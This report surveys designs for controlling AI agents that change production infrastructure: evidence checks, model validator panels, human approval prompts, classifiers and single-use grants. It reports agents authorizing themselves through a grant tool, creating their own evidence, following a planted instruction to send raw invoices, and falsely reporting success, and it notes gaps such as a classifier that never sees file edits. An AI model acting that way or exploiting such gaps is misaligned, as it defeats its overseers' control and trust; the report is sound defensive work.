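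Shajari tested the design on simulated trading. When the market entered an unfamiliar state, the agent's order limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and it could no longer trade live. It regained its authority when the market returned to normal. A more risk-tolerant policy used the same evidence but set the limit at $5,000 and allowed live trading to continue. Changing a dashboard's colour theme had no effect, as intended. These were scripted software tests, and Shajari had declared in advance which facts mattered. They show that the program follows its declared dependencies, but not that the list is complete.

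| Design | What counts as context | When permission lapses |
|---|---|---|
| He and Yu | Measurements, settings, tickets and policy for one proposed change | When the grant expires, the policy version changes or a controller revokes a group of grants |
| Fatmi | The standardised action, the policy and recorded system state | At an optional expiry time, or when an operator or a policy update revokes the permission |
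| Shajari | The agent's make-up and behaviour, its test results and its surroundings | When the agent's justified authority changes |

Infrastructure teams could combine these designs, using Shajari's to determine whether an agent should be repairing firewalls this week and He and Yu's to determine whether it should add a particular rule. The combination would need more evidence, and more people to maintain it, than either design alone.

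### Who supplies the evidence

All of these decisions rest on facts reported by other systems. FORGE, a policy-enforcement system from *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), formally guarantees that the agent follows the policy, provided the facts supplied to the policy are faithful. Shajari likewise does not claim to resist an attacker who forges, suppresses or delays evidence. He and Yu check where evidence comes from and how old it is, but concede that an authorized source can sign false information if it is compromised.

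**Stale evidence** is the easiest to catch, because a program can compare timestamps. The right age limit depends on the fact. A ticket may stay relevant for days, while another engineer can change a firewall's settings in a second. A timestamp can mislead if a monitoring service has stopped measuring and keeps returning its last reading as if it were new.

**Incomplete evidence** is harder to detect because the check covers only facts that somebody thought to require. Suppose a detached volume has a recent backup and an open deletion ticket, but an accounting job attaches it once a quarter. All of the evidence is genuine, but none of it shows that the job exists. He and Yu acknowledge that hidden dependencies can make the consequence score too low.

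Requiring evidence that the volume is no longer needed helps more than accepting the absence of a warning. The contract could require a search of the past year's attachment records and confirmation from the volume's owner. That would probably reveal the quarterly job, although a yearly one might still be missed if the records don't go back far enough.

**False evidence** can come from an honest mistake. *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes restarting a service to fix a memory leak, but has misread a cache, which is memory the service uses on purpose to work faster. Independent data corrects false observations more reliably than false interpretations. A collector that fetched the memory figures itself would expose a leak the agent had invented, but it would help less with a misread cache, because a leak and a cache may both raise memory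 use and somebody would still have to recognise the cache.

Evidence an agent writes shouldn't count as independent support for its own proposal. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) makes this a design rule, so a model's output can't issue its own evidence. UT Austin teaches the same principle. *LoopSkill* (2026), a design for coding agents, applies it to progress reports, so a worker agent's message that a task is finished doesn't count as an acknowledged result.

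Agents can also create evidence less directly. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) tested a rule that required authority to be granted before a release. The agent had access to the tool that granted this authority, so it used the tool to authorize itself and went ahead. The rule checked that a grant existed but not who made it. The researchers fixed this by recording who caused each event and accepting only grants from someone other than the agent.

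The same loophole could affect the firewall example. If the agent can open tickets, it could create INC-101 and then cite it, and the ticketing system would correctly show that the ticket exists. An agent could also create its own evidence by accident, for instance by restarting a service and then treating the resulting slowness as a reason to change the firewall. To exclude such evidence, the collector has to identify which tickets and events the agent caused. This check fails if the agent works under an engineer's account, because its tickets look like the engineer's.

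Rejecting evidence from the agent doesn't stop other people from supplying bad evidence. An attacker who can file a support ticket can describe a convincing fault and suggest a harmful repair. The ticket would be recent, authentic and written by someone other than the agent. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) proposes admitting evidence based on its source, its independence and the exact state it describes. Under such a scheme, a public ticket could prompt an investigation but not be enough to justify a change.

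Even true and independent evidence can belong to a different action. In an example from *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, an agent asks to change ticket 99, but its only complete justification concerns ticket 42. Every fact is current, yet the change is not authorized. A system might also wrongly combine parts of several justifications, such as a backup of one volume and an owner's confirmation for another, and conclude that it may delete either volume. The check must establish that all the evidence concerns the same target and operation. This would also close the gap in the earlier Cedar rule, which accepted a ticket for enlarging a volume as grounds for deleting it.

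Each of these requirements gives the system another reason to refuse a change. Refusals are likely to cluster during serious outages, when repairs are most urgent, because such outages often disable the monitoring that supplies the evidence. In He and Yu's design, stale or missing measurements block new proposals in the affected area, and a top-severity outage can suspend the area and cancel grants that the gateway hasn't yet used. This caution is reasonable if an intruder might have caused the outage, but it would leave an agent bought to repair outages idle during the worst ones. He and Yu would have people make those decisions and still send emergency changes through the same system, with a narrower scope, a shorter-lived grant and a compulsory review afterwards.

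## Getting a second opinion from replicas, models or people

Evidence for a change can be recent, genuine and independent of the agent and still support the wrong repair. Somebody has to judge what the evidence means, and a single judge can be wrong. An organisation can ask for agreement from several servers, several models or another person, but each catches different mistakes.

### What replicas agree on

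In Raft, the consensus protocol that protects Kubernetes' records, one server leads and sends each command to the others. The command becomes final once more than half of all the servers have stored it. Any two majorities share at least one server, so the majority that elects a new leader after a crash always includes a server that has the command. Raft's voting rules stop a server that lacks it from winning. A cluster of 2*f* + 1 servers can therefore lose *f* of them without losing a final command or changing the order of final commands. Paxos gives the same guarantee by a different procedure.

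Both protocols assume that a faulty server may crash or lose messages but doesn't send false ones. Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance (PBFT), a protocol from 1999, also tolerates servers that send conflicting messages to different peers. It needs 3*f* + 1 servers to tolerate *f* faulty ones. With four servers, one of them faulty, a command needs three votes. Any two groups of three have at least two servers in common, and at most one of those is faulty. The cluster could therefore accept two conflicting commands only if a correct server voted for both.

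Consensus among replicas doesn't help if the command itself is a mistake. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a hypothetical database agent that has to free disk space and finds a nearly full backup volume with a directory called `/backups/active/`. The agent takes "active" to mean backups still in progress and deletes the directory's contents, which are the only restore points for the production database. A shell command like this runs inside a container and doesn't pass through Kubernetes' replicated records, but a request to delete the whole backup volume would. Raft would store that request on every server in the right order. A PBFT cluster with no servers sending false messages would do the same, because the agent really did send the request.

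An organisation could keep the voting procedure but ask the voters for judgement instead, so that each vote means "this change is safe". He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, explain why PBFT's guarantee would not hold for such votes. In their example, an operator asks to extend a service account's access from reading to writing in part of a production cluster. Every validator signs correctly, answers in time and never contradicts itself. Enough of them approve the change for it to pass, although it breaks a separation that the company meant to keep. PBFT does not count these validators as faulty, because they followed the protocol even though their judgement was wrong.

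He and Yu therefore count such errors separately. Suppose that of *N* validators at most *f* are malicious, at most *e* others might endorse the same bad change, and at most *u* others might fail to support a good one because they reject it, abstain or time out. A bad change can collect *f* + *e* votes, and a good one can count on only *N* − *f* − *u*. The number of votes required, *q*, has to lie between them:

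*f* + *e* < *q* ≤ *N* − *f* − *u*

With seven validators, one of them malicious and three liable to the same mistake, approval must require at least five votes, because those four could all approve a bad change. If two honest validators might also time out, a good change can count on only four votes, so no threshold blocks bad changes and still reliably passes good ones. Adding validators helps only if the new ones don't make the same mistakes as the old ones. The limits on how many validators will fail in each way are statistical estimates, so even a panel with a suitable threshold can occasionally approve a bad change.

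### A panel of models that can veto

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* is He and Yu's design for such a panel, and it can supply the validators for their Sovereign Assurance Boundary. Each validator is a language model with a role, such as security auditor, database administrator or backup reviewer. It receives the execution contract, the evidence and a read-only copy of the system data that its role may see, and it runs in a container with no network access except a channel to its model. A validator that obeys an instruction planted in a log can therefore cast a bad vote, but it can't change the system.

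The consequence score sets the number of validators on the panel, which was two, four or seven in the tests. Software chooses the validators by a fixed rule that limits how many share a model family or role and how much their past errors overlap. The gateway repeats the selection before it executes anything, so a compromised coordinator can't substitute validators that are likely to approve.

Each validator *i* has a weight *wᵢ* for its reliability in the field and a confidence *cᵢ* for the particular vote. The control system calculates the confidence from past accuracy and the completeness of the evidence, because a model's own claim to be certain is a poor guide. A change needs

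Σ *wᵢcᵢ* (over the validators that approve) ≥ τ

where the threshold τ rises with the consequence score. Suppose that three validators with a weight of 1 approve a deletion with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and a fourth rejects it. The total is 2.4, which passes a threshold of 2. But certain roles hold a veto on certain kinds of change. If the fourth validator is the backup reviewer and its confidence reaches the veto level, the system refuses the deletion whatever the total. A hesitant objection from the same reviewer wouldn't count as a veto.

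He and Yu tested the panel on invented changes to Kubernetes clusters, databases and access rights. They used 100 scenarios for calibration and reported results on 250 other safe changes and 120 unsafe ones, each run five times.

| Reviewer | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules in Open Policy Agent | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing agent, checking its own change | 18.5% | 8.7% |
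| A panel built on one small model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| The full panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The 0.3% is about two approvals in 600 trials. The panel approved 3.7% of unsafe changes without vetoes and 6.9% without its diversity rules. When He and Yu replaced the specialist roles with generic ones, it approved 14.8% of unsafe changes and rejected 15.1% of safe ones. Telling each model what to look for seems to matter at least as much as using several models.

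The design of the comparisons favours the panel, though. The single agent reviewed its own proposal, and He and Yu don't report how one strong, independent validator would have done. The one-model panel used a compact model, while the full panel could draw on two frontier models, so some of the difference may come from the models' ability rather than their diversity. The fixed rules used only the structured request. If a company had also supplied the number of restorable backups, it could have written a rule to cover the deletion they missed.

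The scenarios are also synthetic. The calibration and test sets come from the same collection, built on a dozen template families, and are more uniform than real changes will be.

The panel took a median of 1.45 seconds for the least risky changes and 4.12 seconds for the riskiest, and cost about half a cent to eight cents per change. He and Yu report 185 milliseconds for a panel in their other prototype, which is therefore probably too low for one that calls large models. Either panel is fast enough for changing a firewall rule. Their comparison with people is less useful because they assumed, rather than measured, a median wait of 12 minutes for human approval.

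### How shared mistakes weaken a vote

Suppose that each of three validators misses 10% of bad changes, and that their errors are independent. A bad change passes a two-of-three vote if exactly two validators miss it or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

Now suppose that in 5% of cases all three share a blind spot, such as reading "active" the way the database agent did. Each validator still misses 10% overall, so in the remaining 95% of cases it must miss 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3%. The vote then passes

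0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.053² × 0.947 + 0.053³) ≈ 5.8%

Each validator is exactly as accurate as before, but the panel lets through twice as many bad changes.

| Requirement | Bad changes passed, independent errors | Bad changes passed, 5% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One validator approves | 10% | 10% |
| Two of three approve | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| All three approve | 0.1% | 5.0% |

A stricter vote can't reduce the rate of wrong approvals below 5%, and neither can a larger panel if the new members share the blind spot. Requiring unanimous approval also blocks more good changes. If each validator wrongly rejects 5% of good changes, independently of the others, a panel of three rejects 14% of them when approval must be unanimous, but less than 1% when two approvals are enough.

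Recent measurements suggest that language models share many of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs. The three models averaged 92% correct. When one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. The majority was right on 93.3% of pairs, compared with about 98% for three independent judges of the same accuracy.

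Frontier models from different companies still made correlated errors. The average correlation was 0.42, compared with 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Frontier models shared far fewer errors with small open models, but the small models were wrong much more often. A mixed panel of eleven models scored 91.5%, slightly below the three frontier models alone. The mixed panel did best on a second set of questions about safety.

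The Kish formula turns the average correlation φ between judges' errors into an effective number of votes for a panel of *k*:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models, from seven families, judging whether one sentence followed from another. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and at that correlation a panel of any size would stay below 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, close to the blind spot in the example above. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. However, Kohli chose sentences on which people often disagree, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

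A panel adds less when its members' errors are not independent, and it can even do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. But *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling data for online shops, found that a panel of 21 judge configurations still outperformed every individual judge, although it was worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

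Better models may not solve this either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate models overlap more.

These studies didn't test changes to infrastructure. He and Yu simulated correlated errors among the validators on their panel, and unsafe approvals rose from 0.1% with independent errors to 0.8% at a correlation of 0.5 and 8.4% when all errors coincided. The 0.3% they observed corresponds to a correlation below 0.25, which is lower than other researchers found among frontier models. Separate roles and data may have made the validators more independent, or the invented dangers may have been easy to recognise.

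An organisation can test the panel by giving it the organisation's own past bad changes and counting how many get past every member. It can also add a validator that isn't a language model, such as a program that tries to restore another copy of the database, whose result doesn't depend on what anyone thinks "active" means.

### What a human reviewer needs to see

A person may know something that no system has recorded, for example that the finance department still needs a volume every April. Whether they use that knowledge depends partly on what the approval prompt shows.

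In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four prompts on 80 volunteers, who made 12 decisions each. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

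| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last prompt quoted the user's limits, stated the exact transfer, and explained in one statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. The reviewer could open the events behind that statement. Every fact in the prompt was also in the log. The improvement over the log is statistically uncertain, and much smaller than the gain from the first prompt to the last. But reviewers with the best prompt still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, in a test where half of all requests were unsafe.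 An engineer who sees one bad request in a thousand will probably be less alert.

Many prompts in use are closer to the first row of the table. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most production prompts show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review was part of the problem in 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command without its effects. For example, someone who approves `python3 setup.py` authorizes whatever code the script contains.

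For a storage deletion, a useful prompt would identify the volume and its owner, list the systems that have used it in the past year, and state whether a tested copy exists and how long restoring it would take. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether an action is recoverable. In the Opus 5 incident, the reviewer would have needed to read "empties the live database" instead of `prisma migrate diff`.

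Like the rest of the evidence, these facts should come from the systems concerned and not from the agent.

### How approval turns into habit

Even a good approval prompt can fail if the reviewer has already seen many that day. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they grew less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under pressure. In 80 of the file reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session.

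*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of whole plans. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users evidently think about some requests, and a plan gives them an outcome to consider instead of one command.

Anthropic also tested 1,053 paid testers by replacing the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Of these, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own systems and had less to lose than an engineer in production, so engineers may refuse more often in real operations. These differences don't explain the decline over a session as easily.

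Asking people to approve fewer actions doesn't guarantee that they will review each one more carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant. The 34 who had to review each of the assistant's 18 actions blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task. Twelve of them let it permanently delete an old timesheet that nobody had asked it to touch.

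Another group set rules in advance and saw about 11 prompts each. They blocked less overreach because they mostly chose "ask me" and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Writing the rules may have made them feel that the boundaries were already settled. Yan assigned some members of this group without randomisation, which weakens the comparison, but the result still counts against the idea that reducing prompts is enough.

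It is better to reduce the permission prompts that don't require a real decision. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites an Anthropic figure that running commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can do little damage, cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. Sandboxing works well for tests and experiments, but a deletion in production still requires a decision because the agent has to leave the sandbox to do it.

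### Automated approvers

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block an action. It became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reads and edits to files inside the project skip the classifier. For other actions, a quick first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. A second stage then reasons at length about whatever the first flagged.

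The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the decision, and text on a malicious web page can't reach the classifier directly. However, the classifier sometimes can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier has no way to check whether a query returned that name or the agent made it up.

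| Classifier | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage makes the tool much less annoying but somewhat less safe. That is a sensible tradeoff for coding, but a company protecting production might prefer to use the stricter stage and have a person review the actions it refuses. The miss rate was measured on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 10% to close to 30%.

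In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

In the August test, auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands that testers saw. Testers had approved 800 of those, and they refused only six of the 116 that auto mode allowed. Combining their refusals with auto mode's would therefore have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943. If testers' errors had been independent of auto mode's, they should have caught about 16 of the 116. Machines and people may overlook some of the same commands, so an organisation can't simply multiply their miss rates to estimate how safe the two are together.

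Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse result on a harder test. In 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios from operations work, auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of these actions changed the system through file edits, which never reach the classifier. The report quotes Anthropic's older approval figure of 93%, so the test probably used an earlier version than the August study did. The two results also measure different things, because Anthropic's testers saw clearly dangerous commands, while production changes are often dangerous only because of a detail outside the command.

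Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Its own test doesn't necessarily contradict that advice, because it measured people clicking through a long series of prompts rather than reviewing changes carefully. None of these studies measured how many bad production changes an engineer catches when given ten minutes, the right information and responsibility for the system.

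### Matching the reviewer to the change

Companies faced a similar choice before they had agents. Many sent changes to a change advisory board, a regular meeting of managers and specialists who approved other teams' requests. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim surveyed software organisations for their book *Accelerate* (2018) and found that approval by an outside manager or board was correlated with slower delivery and recovery from failures, but not with fewer failed changes. They recommended review by a colleague on the same team, supported by automated tests. A survey can't establish cause, but the result is plausible, since a board that reads summaries of many changes knows less about each one than an engineer who works on the system.

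For agents, this argues against sending every proposal to a central group of approvers. It also argues for choosing reviewers by what they can find out about the change:

| Reviewer | Speed | Independence from the agent's mistakes | Who answers for the decision | Changes it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program with fixed rules | Milliseconds | High for the facts it checks itself | Whoever wrote the rules | Frequent changes with known dangers, such as restarts |
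| One classifier | Usually seconds | Limited, especially if it shares the agent's model | The team that chose to rely on it | Reversible work with a small blast radius |
| A validator panel | 1.5 to 4 seconds in He and Yu's test | Better with different roles and data, but unproven in production | The team that set its members and thresholds | Unusual changes that people can undo, such as returning to an earlier release |
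| A person who knows the system | Minutes or longer | High if the facts don't come from the agent | A named person | Irreversible deletions, wider access rights, exposure of private data |

The table has no row for replicas because they don't judge changes. They are still useful for storing approvals, so that a crash can't lose an approval or leave two servers with different versions of it.

The reviewers can also work in sequence. Before an agent deletes a production volume, a program can confirm that a second copy restores correctly, and a panel of validators can reject proposals that don't fit the ticket. The volume's owner then needs to read only the proposals that pass both checks. The approval prompt should probably show the owner the facts before the panel's verdict, because someone who first reads that seven validators approved may look less closely.

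Accountability depends on choosing the right approver as well as recording a name. The engineer running the agent may want the job finished and may not know who else uses the volume. The owner of the data should approve a deletion. If the owner is asleep, a change that can't be undone should normally wait until morning.

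## Executing exactly what was approved, and being able to undo it

An agent may send the command to delete a volume half an hour after the volume's owner approves the deletion. In that time, the agent could alter the command, a second copy of the agent could send it too, or someone could start using the volume again. The organisation therefore has to control execution as well as approval. It also needs a way to undo changes, because even a careful approver will sometimes approve the wrong one.

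### Three failures after approval

*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) describes three ways a valid approval can still lead to the wrong result. Its example is draining a node, which means moving the work off one machine in a cluster and taking that machine out of service.

An agent with permission to drain a test node might present that permission with the name of a production database node. If the gateway checks only that the permission is genuine, it drains the database node. Two tasks might also present the same permission to two gateways at the same moment, and it would pass as valid and unused at both. Or the agent's call might time out after the target has made the change. Without confirmation, the agent sends the call again, which can do damage if each run has a further effect, as adding a server does.

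As in the Sovereign Assurance Boundary, the agent holds only a grant and a gateway holds the credentials. KedgeFlow ties each grant to an allowance that permits one use. The gateway then works through these steps:

1. It checks who is calling and whether the grant is genuine and in date, and compares the request with the grant field by field, including the node's name and expected version number. A request for a different node fails here and leaves the allowance unused.
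2. It claims the allowance in a store that all gateways share. A single indivisible transaction checks that the allowance is unused and marks it as used, so two gateways can't both succeed.
3. It obtains a credential that works only for the target.
4. It checks again that the policy behind the grant is still in force.
5. It sends the call. The target compares the node's current version with the expected one and makes the change only if they match.
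6. It records the result, or records the outcome as unknown if no answer arrives.

The allowance stays used whatever happens after step 2. If the gateway crashes at step 3, the agent loses its permission without changing anything and must ask again. This is inconvenient, but returning the allowance automatically would be worse, because a crashed gateway often has no record of whether its call reached the target. Replacing an unused grant with a newer one doesn't add a second use, since both refer to the same allowance.

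The target has to check the version itself, as part of making the change. If the gateway reads the version and then sends the call, another engineer can alter the node between the two steps. Some targets can't combine the check and the change in one operation, and with those the gateway can only shorten the time between them.

The single-use guarantee also depends on the shared store. If an operator restores that store from yesterday's backup, permissions used since the backup become valid again. If the approval system processes one ticket twice and issues two separate permissions, the gateway will honour both.

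### What the KedgeFlow tests covered

He and Yu first tested the shared store alone. They had 32 or 128 callers compete for each allowance, in batches of 1, 8 and 32 allowances. The 6,560 attempts produced exactly one success for each of the 82 allowances and 6,478 refusals. Other tests sent requests through the whole gateway to a mock target:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| A grant for one node, presented with the name of another | Refused, with the allowance unused |
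| 32 simultaneous calls with one grant | One change and 31 refusals |
| A second call after the response to the first was lost | Refused, with the outcome still recorded as unknown |
| A harmful drain that a deliberately permissive policy allowed | Carried out |

In the last row, the gateway executed exactly what the policy had approved, but the policy was wrong. Matching a request to its grant protects the decision from tampering, but it does not correct errors in the policy.

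The tests show that the software follows its design, but they provide much less evidence that it would work in real use. Everything ran on one workstation, including all three copies of the shared store, and the researchers didn't crash any of them. A script simulated the compromised agent, and the approvals and user identities were test inputs. The tests didn't call any real cloud service, database or Kubernetes cluster, so they don't show how many production systems can make the version check that step 5 relies on.

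### When nobody knows whether the change happened

Refusing a retry prevents a duplicate, but it can leave the job undone. If the timed-out call never reached the target, the faulty node is still in service, and someone has to find that out.

The obvious answer is to let the agent look before it tries again. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested this with nine recent models on simulated services such as billing, email and software deployment, in 25,930 episodes. Frontier models with instructions to perform each action exactly once did well or badly depending on what had happened to the original request:

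| What happened to the request | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| It took effect, but the response was lost | 0.5% |
| It was still on its way when the agent gave up waiting | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

If a request is delayed, the agent may check, find nothing and send it again, and then both requests arrive. Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this without a known limit on how late a request can arrive. Until the delayed request arrives, the agent can't tell it from a lost one, so an agent that always finishes the job after a loss must sometimes repeat it after a delay. Waiting longer helps only if the limit is known and short. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour per episode left more duplicates than the alternative below.

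That alternative is an **idempotency key**, a unique label on a request. The server carries out a request with a given key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result, so a client can safely resend until it gets a reply. When every operation accepted such a key, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% of episodes. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the retry. When software outside the model attached the keys, 99% of episodes ended with every action done exactly once.

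In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. The models completed 79% of the test workflows when nothing went wrong. When a response was lost in workflows they could otherwise complete, simple retrying produced a correct result only 21% of the time. Adding keys to every operation raised that to 97%.

In four workflows where a change with several parts stopped halfway, neither retrying nor using keys ever led to a full recovery. Checking the state before retrying succeeded 26% of the time, all in one workflow where the agent could see that a new service already existed and only needed to redirect traffic to it. In another workflow, the interrupted command had left a lock file that blocked every later command, so the agent needed a permitted way to repair the state as well as knowledge of it.

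This suggests that a gateway should attach the key itself and prefer targets that honour keys. It should also not rely on the agent's own report of the outcome, since agents in Li's tests reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated something.

### Grants that go out of date

An unused grant that matches the request can still be wrong if the system has changed since the approval. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) presents a gateway that checks for such changes just before it acts. In the paper's example, an agent has approval to open port 443 to a range of internal addresses, but the company takes that part of the network out of service before the agent uses the grant.

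The gateway compares the evidence from the time of approval, *E*, with the live state, *Sₜ*:

*distance*(*project*(*E*), *project*(*Sₜ*)) ≤ ε

The projection keeps only the facts that matter for this change, such as the existing firewall rules, and ε is the largest distance the organisation will tolerate. If the distance exceeds ε, the gateway refuses the change and the agent must resubmit its proposal. Somebody still has to choose which facts to include, and a projection that covers the firewall's rules but not the servers behind it would miss a new database that the open port exposes.

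The organisation can also withdraw approvals it has already given. A shared counter works much like Shajari's epoch, except that an operator can advance it during a security incident to cancel every outstanding grant at once. This is quick and simple, but it also cancels harmless grants.

After these checks, the gateway requests a temporary credential limited to the approved operation and target. On Kubernetes the credential lasts 60 seconds, but on AWS the minimum is 15 minutes. AWS policies may also be unable to restrict details such as the port, so a proxy inspects the request before it reaches AWS.

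He and Yu measured speed on live AWS and Kubernetes services, so their evidence on speed is stronger than KedgeFlow's. The gateway added about 28 milliseconds to a Kubernetes change and 137 to an AWS firewall change, although the paper's conclusion gives 195 for AWS. Either AWS delay would be too short for an engineer changing a firewall to notice. Fetching the current state for the drift check took more than half of the AWS time.

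The researchers also injected nine kinds of fault, including altered requests, reused grants and outdated policies, with 1,000 cases of each, and the gateway refused them all. Because fixed code makes each decision, 1,000 cases of one fault add little beyond what a handful would show, and the tests don't cover faults that nobody thought to inject. The crash tests are more informative. In 25 of 50 crashes, the gateway went down during or just after its call to the target. It recovered by querying the target with the call's idempotency key, and recorded every outcome correctly without repeating a change.

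With zero tolerance for drift, the gateway refused 4.2% of requests in a simulated workload. Background edits to descriptions and labels triggered some of these refusals, so some of the refused changes were probably still safe. A looser tolerance would let more of them through, but the gateway might also miss an important difference.

Cancelled grants remained usable for up to 5.2 seconds, because each gateway refreshes its copy of the counter every five seconds. Cancellation is therefore fast enough to stop a queue of pending changes, but not a change that the gateway is about to execute. If a gateway loses contact with the counter, it refuses everything once its copy expires. The drift check can also miss a recent change, because a cloud provider may report slightly outdated state. A version check by the target is safer where available.

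The evidence an agent relies on can change as well as the target. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that relies on a supplier's certificate, which the issuer withdraws while the agent is still working on the order. The hash of the agent's copy still matches, but the certificate is no longer valid. The paper's design locks the relevant data, evidence, policy and approvals until the system has saved the change. A strict mode requires everything the agent relied on to be unchanged, while a looser mode accepts new values if the action still passes under them. A prototype blocked every injected inconsistency and added about 3 milliseconds per change. However, locks make other writers wait, and the system can't lock a certificate's status unless the issuer cooperates.

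### Two sound approvals and one outage

All the checks so far concern one change at a time. Suppose a service runs on three nodes and needs at least two. One agent has approval to drain node A for an update, and another has approval to drain node B because its disk is failing. Each approver sees three healthy nodes and correctly concludes that two will remain. If both agents go ahead, one node remains and the service fails.

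He and Yu use this example to show the limit of KedgeFlow. Neither agent changes its target or uses its grant twice, and the version check passes on both nodes because nobody has altered either one. A drift check that counts healthy nodes would stop the second agent if the first had already finished, but not if both gateways counted three nodes before either drain began.

What the agents share is the service's spare capacity, so that is what they have to reserve. Let *h* be the number of healthy nodes, *r* the number reserved for drains that haven't finished, and *m* the minimum the service needs. A new drain may start only if

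*h* − *r* − 1 ≥ *m*

The first agent's request gives 3 − 0 − 1 = 2, which is enough, and the store raises *r* to 1 in the same transaction. The second agent's request gives 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so it has to wait. When the first drain finishes, *h* falls to 2 and *r* returns to 0 at the same time, and the second agent still has to wait until node A is back. If a drain's outcome is unknown, the reservation must stay until someone finds out, because releasing it early would recreate the original problem.

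KedgeFlow doesn't yet provide such reservations, but Kubernetes has a version for this case. Kubernetes' *Safely Drain a Node* describes a setting called a PodDisruptionBudget, which sets how many copies of a program must stay available. If a program has three copies and a minimum of two, several people or agents can issue drain commands at once, but Kubernetes lets only one copy be unavailable at a time and blocks the other drains until that copy has recovered.

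This protection works only for teams that have set a budget, and only for drains that go through Kubernetes. An agent that switches off the underlying machine through the cloud provider bypasses it. Budgets also don't cover other shared limits, such as a monthly spending cap that applies to two agents that are each adding servers. Still, where the target has its own mechanism, using it is easier than building a reservation system around the gateway.

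### Which changes can be reversed

Since none of these checks can catch every mistake, it matters whether a change can be reversed. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' operations into five classes:

| Class | Example | Suggested default |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading a record | Act |
| Restorable | Saving a code change to local history | Act, then notify |
| Compensable: a further action reaches an acceptable result at a known cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
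| Hard to recover | Changing access rights | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Sending data to outsiders | Never act alone |

Restoring an earlier state exactly requires that someone recorded it in full, that the agent or person responsible can write it back without help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. An audit log that lists a deleted record's contents may meet only the first condition.

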